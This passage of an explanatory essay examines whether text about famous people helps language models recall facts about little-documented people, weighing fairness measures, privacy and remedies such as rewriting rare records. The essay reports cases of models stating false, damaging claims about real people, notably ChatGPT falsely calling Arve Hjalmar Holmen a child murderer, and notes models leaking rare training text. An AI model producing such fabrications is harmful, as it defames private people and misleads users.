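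Much of the text about people outside English-speaking countries is in other languages, and *Do You Know About My Nation?* found that models transfer facts poorly between languages. Models often did better in Western languages than in a country's own language, even on questions about that country.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also suggests that English text matters most. For a set of institutions and places, English page views were a much better predictor of whether models got a fact right than the number of Wikipedia language editions was. The number of editions did not improve the prediction once page views were included.

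However, the audit of 36 models repeated its questions in Chinese for 240 people and other subjects, and no group's recognition rate changed by more than 4 points. The audit counts a subject as recognized if the model states any one specific fact about it, so it could miss facts that a model can state in only one language. Neither result shows whether English biographies of celebrities help a model extract facts from a single biography in Yoruba. The model might connect names to facts in the same way in both languages, or it might have to relearn part of that process for Yoruba.

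In experiments with invented people, text about celebrities helped models less with questions about little-documented people when the two groups' biographies had different formats. Researchers have not tested this directly with real people, whose documents differ much more. A film star has encyclopedia articles and interviews, while a farmer may appear only in a land register or a court record. If a social minority appears mostly in such records, text about celebrities may help models less with questions about its members than with questions about equally little-documented people who have ordinary short biographies.

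A model may have more trouble recognizing that a name refers to one person when the name is split into many tokens that rarely occur together. The 2023 experiment couldn't reveal this problem because both groups' names came from the same lists. A model could learn to handle "Anya" and "Forger" from celebrities' biographies, but text about celebrities with English names may give it little training on the tokens in a Tamil or Igbo name.

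## What fairness asks for, and whether indirect help is enough

If text about well-documented people helped real models as much as it helped the small ones in the 2023 experiment, people could still disagree about whether the outcome was fair. The same results can count as fair under one common measure and unfair under another. Some people would also prefer that a model couldn't answer questions about them at all.

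### Different measures, different verdicts

When everyone had five varied biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li's model answered 96.6% of questions correctly. The table compares this with the two scores for people with one biography. The 96.6% comes from a separate run with no little-documented people, so the comparison is only illustrative.

| Measure | Without added people | With added people |
|---|---|---|
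| Accuracy, well-documented people | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy, little-documented people | 4.4% | 86.8% |
| Gap in accuracy | 92.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Second accuracy as a share of the first | 4.6% | 89.9% |
| Errors about little-documented people for each error about well-documented people | 28 | 3.9 |

Judged by the gap, the problem is mostly solved. US employment regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's hiring rate is less than 80% of another's, and by that standard 89.9% would pass. But the model is still wrong about little-documented people almost four times as often. If errors were independent, it would get all six facts right for 81% of the well-documented people and only 43% of the others. (The true figures would probably be somewhat higher, since a model that gets an employer right will usually get the work city right too.)

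The accuracy gap and the ratio of error rates can move in opposite directions. If a better model raised accuracy to 99.5% for well-documented people and 95% for little-documented people, the gap would fall to 4.5 points, but errors would now be ten times as common for little-documented people as for well-documented ones.

A small gap isn't always good news either. When everyone had one shuffled biography, accuracy was 4.4% for everyone, so there was no gap. If we judged training sets only by the gap, we would choose this one, although it is worse for everybody. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality, and it is a good reason to also look at the worst-off group's accuracy.

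Badhe and colleagues warn that a single average score can hide failures on rare facts. Suppose 95% of users' questions are about well-documented people. Average accuracy would be 92.0% without the added people and 96.1% with them. A developer who watched only the average might never notice that accuracy on little-documented people was 4.4% without the added people. Adding them would raise that accuracy by 82 points, but the developer would see an improvement of only 4 points in the average.

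None of these figures is about a social minority, but the gap between well-documented and little-documented people can produce a gap between social groups. If accuracy depends only on how well documented a person is, the gap between two social groups is

(difference in the share who are well documented) × (accuracy gap between well-documented and little-documented people).

For example, if 30% of the men in a field and 10% of the women are well documented, the accuracy gap between men and women would be 18.4 points (0.2 × 92.2) without transfer and 2.0 points with it. This assumes that transfer helps little-documented men and women equally. If transfer raised accuracy to 86.8% for little-documented men but only 70% for little-documented women, the gap would be 17.1 points, almost as large as before, even though accuracy had risen greatly for both groups.

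### The case for indirect help

Every large model already trains on text about famous people, so whatever help this text gives requires nothing extra from the developer. It may also reach people whom nobody would think to include in a program of direct help. A developer who wants to improve coverage of underrepresented people directly has to decide who qualifies, find text about them and perhaps collect sensitive information such as their ethnicity. Transfer from text about famous people requires none of these steps, and in the experiment it helped 100,000 people without any change to the text about them.

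The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities can be just if they benefit the people who are worst off, and his test requires comparing them with the alternatives. In the experiment, adding well-documented people to the training data greatly improved the model's answers about little-documented people. But including five varied biographies of each little-documented person would have helped them more. It would also have taken less new text, with 400,000 extra biographies instead of the 500,000 about the well-documented people.

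Outside the experiment, text about celebrities is easier to get because it already exists, whereas someone would have to produce the extra text about everybody else. But current models already have whatever help text about celebrities gives. That help may be a reason to keep celebrities in the training data, but it won't close the gaps that remain.

### Who gets documented, and who gets left out

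Indirect help also leaves encyclopedia and news writers to decide who becomes well documented. Their choices have a wide influence. Kronk cites an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in which the models cited or paraphrased Wikipedia for 58% of definitional and factual queries. Badhe and colleagues describe a cycle in which models promote already popular ideas, and training on model-written text then erodes rare facts further. Transfer could slow this cycle by making rare facts easier to extract, but it can't document people who have been left out.

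Researchers often discuss such omissions using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, which *Equity Bias* (2026) defines as harm to people "in their capacity as knowers". Fricker distinguishes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker too little credibility, from hermeneutical injustice, in which a society lacks the concepts to make sense of some people's experiences. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies the concept of testimonial injustice to models that fail to recognize contributions in less dominant languages. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) extends the concept of hermeneutical injustice to unequal access to information.

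These concepts fit some errors and omissions better than others. When a model gets a retired accountant's birthday wrong, nobody has doubted his word, so it is hard to see how the error harms him as a knower. A little-known Nigerian botanist has a stronger complaint if a model leaves her out when asked who discovered a plant she discovered. Nigerian students are also worse off if models tell them less about their own country's scientists than they tell American students about theirs.

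Transfer could help the students, at least when they already have a name to ask about. Whether it would help the botanist is less clear, because her problem is that her name doesn't come up. Every question in the 2023 experiment started from a name, so the results offer no evidence about questions whose answer should be a name.

### False statements about private people

A false answer can do more damage than an omission. When the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that took up his case. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve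 Hjalmar Holmen* notes that nobody has explained how ChatGPT came to give those details.

Better recall could make this kind of error more believable. Anyone who checks a short biography that is almost entirely wrong will soon find out. But if five of its six statements are right, someone who checks two at random has a two-in-three chance of finding no mistake, and may then trust the rest.

Transfer is also unlikely to stop a model from inventing a crime, because the model has no stored fact to extract. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models began giving confident wrong answers about people missing from the training data at the same time as they began learning facts about the people in it. The models were less confident about the unknown people than about the known ones, but still overconfident. If frequently mentioned people help a model learn to recall facts sooner, they may also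 make these false answers appear sooner, though the study didn't test this directly.

In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune the model and pay a fine. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search (Euronews, 2025). noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer now that it looks people up online, but objects that the false information may still be inside the model.

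Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the complaint, according to Jansen's October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Jansen argues that an invented statement about a real person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional.

The same problem can affect famous people when a fact about them is rarely written down. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* describes an earlier complaint over ChatGPT repeatedly getting a public figure's birth date wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block the date, but only by blocking everything else about the person too.

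### When obscurity protects people

Accurate answers don't always benefit the person they are about. Someone who appears once in an old court record may be much better off if a model can't connect the record to their name. If transfer makes such facts easy to extract, it will harm some people by making models more accurate about them.

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) proposes that a model holds personal data about someone if it has learned a fact about them well enough that a user can recover it. The proposal builds on the GDPR, which covers information about an identifiable person that others can obtain by reasonably likely means. In the 2023 experiment, a user could get Anya's employer from the model without the added group by typing in most of her biography, but someone who has the biography probably doesn't need the model. Her name is usually enough once the group is added.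 Text about other people may therefore determine whether a model holds Anya's personal data in practice, even when the text about her stays the same.

Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, holds that language models contain no personal data and that regulators should look at what the whole system outputs, according to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*. Transfer would matter here too, because it changes the outputs.

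Models may already expose little-documented people by leaking training text about them. Badhe and colleagues cite research showing that models are most likely to leak rare training examples word for word, and they warn that repeating these examples to improve recall also raises this risk. A model can therefore leak text about a person even when it struggles to answer questions about them, much like the model in the original experiment that could recite some people's biographies but not use them. Training on varied biographies might reduce word-for-word copying, but it would also let anyone get the facts by asking.

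Audits suggest that models can already predict some facts about ordinary people. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) examines eight models and presents a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their names. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 458 participants in total and finds that GPT-4o could predict 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy.

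GPT-4o may not have stored 11 facts about each participant, since a model can often guess gender or native language from a name, and a random guess is right half the time if a feature has two equally common values. An audit could separate guesses from stored facts by asking the same questions about invented people with similar names. The distinction matters because transfer affects only the stored facts, although a correct guess about something private may be just as unwelcome.

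A developer could protect private people by removing their names from the training text, but automatic tools miss some names more than others, so some people would get less protection. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models were 20% to 40% worse at recognizing names that are easily mistaken for something other than a person's name.

### Rewriting rare records

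For people who do want models to be accurate about them, the most direct remedy is to train models on more varied text about them. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small language model to rewrite rare but important records before pretraining. The small model doesn't need prior information about the subject, because the record contains all the facts.

Even a little rewriting helps. With only two reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the position probe could predict the first token of every kind of fact at least 90% of the time at the first position tested. Translating the biographies from English to French raised question accuracy to about 40%. Rewriting doesn't require longer training, because 80,000 steps can include one biography 540 times or each of five versions 108 times.

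A real model would need more training text if the original records appear too rarely for it to store them. Training a model on 73 tokens about each of 100 million people, repeated 90 times, would take 657 billion tokens. That is about 22% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, an open collection of training text for the OLMo models. Ninety repetitions is the lower estimate for the little-documented people in the 2023 experiment. Large models may need fewer, but this text would also leave less room in the model for everything else.

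Rewriting can also introduce errors. Llama made up family details for Nicole Kevin Pratt, which did no harm because Pratt is fictional, but similar additions to a real person's record would teach the model something false about that person. A developer would need to check that every rewritten version contains the original facts and no new ones.

In *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to get the benefit of rewriting without rewriting each new document. They added small networks to a model's early layers to make slight, random changes to its activations. They trained these networks on paraphrased sentences, so that the changes would have about the same effect on the model as rewording the text. The networks also learn to limit the changes at important words such as names, where too much noise could change the meaning.

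The trained networks then improved learning from other documents. They worked better than fine-tuning on paraphrases, and combining the two methods worked better still. This is also a kind of indirect help, because paraphrases of some documents make it easier to learn from others. But the models had probably already trained on many of the test documents, so it is harder to tell how well the method would work for a person who doesn't appear in their training data.

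Active Reading, a method that Meta researchers published in 2025, uses far more generated text. The model devises its own ways to study a document and trains on the material it writes. After studying the relevant Wikipedia pages, a model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 66% of a set of difficult factual questions, about four times its score after ordinary fine-tuning on the same pages. The researchers also trained a model on a trillion tokens of such material. This shows that rewriting can work at the scale of real pretraining, but everyone with a Wikipedia page is already fairly well documented.

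### Mixing questions into pretraining

Including questions in pretraining works about as well as adding well-documented people. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in questions about half of the people, their model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half with the template biographies and 77.7% with the Llama-written ones. When they added well-documented people instead, the figures were 86.8% and 76.3%.

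Mixing questions into the training data doesn't require adding more people, but it took many questions. Four out of five entries were questions, and accuracy was lower with fewer questions. Real training data contain a much smaller share of questions. Only 2% of the tokens used to train the original Llama came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Questions, too, can only indirectly help people they don't mention. The developer still has to choose whom to ask about, and questions from popular trivia will mostly be about people who are already well documented. Writing questions about little-documented people would help those people directly and might help others like them, especially others with similar names who appear in similar kinds of document.

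### Adding people after pretraining

Pretraining is expensive, so a developer who notices a gap will usually want to fix it in an existing model. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their small models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models forgot much of what they had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. The damage was worse with more new people. With longer training, the models began to learn the new facts.

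Adding new people was difficult partly because the models already gave confident wrong answers about them, which they had to unlearn first. The models' attention patterns stayed stable, so they had probably not lost their general method of looking up facts. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the forgetting in a simple network with no attention layers, which suggests that learning new facts damages old ones stored in the feed-forward layers. Mixing text about the original people into fine-tuning helped the models recover some of the lost facts but didn't prevent the initial loss.

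Adding data about underrepresented people late in training can therefore harm people the model could already answer questions about. The study doesn't report which of them are harmed most. If the model loses its most weakly stored facts first, the harm will fall on other little-documented people.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied continued pretraining, in which an existing model trains on new documents in the same way as before. They chose 100 people and places, half mentioned much more often than the rest, and collected about 9,000 Wikipedia pages that mention them. They trained three models on the latest versions of these pages and, after every pass through the pages, asked each model ten questions about each person or place.

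Mousavi and colleagues counted a subject as learned when its score reached 60%. By this standard, the models learned little about the less frequent subjects or learned them only briefly, and they never learned some of these subjects. The average scores show a different pattern. The table compares each model before the extra training with its best version during that training.

| Model | More frequent subjects | Less frequent subjects |
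|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 49% → 56% | 33% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 63% | 44% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% → 50% | 22% → 33% |

The less frequent subjects gained about as much as the others. They started lower, so the same improvement was less likely to take them past 60%. As with the 2023 result, whether one group appears to have missed out depends on the measure used.

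The gains were small for both groups, though, and didn't last. When the researchers trained the smallest model for 100 passes on only the main page about each subject, its score peaked at about 37% within five passes and then fell to 20–23%. Its score on tests of unrelated skills fell from 50% to below 30%. Giving the models access to the pages when they answered worked better for the less frequent subjects in all three.

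The study may make continued pretraining look worse than it is. The researchers updated only some of the weights in the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues' model learned almost no new facts when they trained only those layers. The researchers also didn't rewrite the pages, and Active Reading's results suggest that existing models can learn much more from varied material. On the other hand, even the less frequent subjects appeared in at least 1,000 documents in OLMo's training data, so someone with a single biography would probably be harder to add.

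### Answering or declining to answer

No single remedy answers all of these complaints, and text about well-documented people helps with only some of them.

| Complaint | Most direct remedy | Does text about well-documented people help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has stored facts about a person but can't answer questions about them | Rewriting the record or mixing questions into pretraining | Yes, in the 2023 experiment |
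| The training text says nothing about the person | Writing or finding documents about them | No |
| Fewer members of a social minority are well documented | Better documentation of that minority | Only if transfer works well for its members |
| The model invents accusations | Declining to answer or consulting a reliable source | Probably not, and it may make them more believable |
| The person doesn't want strangers to learn about them from a model | Leaving the record out or declining to answer | No, it may make matters worse |

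A developer can't always satisfy both a person who wants accurate answers and one who wants no answers. Even if everyone wanted accuracy, the developer would have to decide how sure the model must be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a false answer costs c. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the model should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c).

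If a false answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. With the accuracies from the experiment, a model that applied this threshold to everyone, but could judge only which group a person belongs to, would answer questions about well-documented people and decline all questions about little-documented people. This would prevent the 13.2% of answers about them that are false, but also withhold the 86.8% that are right. A lower threshold for little-documented people would allow more answers about them, but they would also have to put up with more false ones.

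This choice would arise less often if a model could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong, because it could withhold only those. Improving accuracy on questions about little-documented people also helps, since at 96.6% accuracy, answers about them would pass the same threshold as answers about everyone else.

The threshold should also depend on the question. Naming the wrong university is usually a nuisance, but falsely saying that someone was convicted of murder can ruin their life, so a model should have far stronger evidence before it mentions a crime. Privacy also depends on the kind of fact. The botanist may want models to answer questions about her discoveries but not to give out her birth date or home town. A developer could try to make models accurate about people's public work and have them decline questions about the private lives of people who aren't public figures.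 The developer would need to rewrite only part of each record, but would still have to decide who counts as a public figure.
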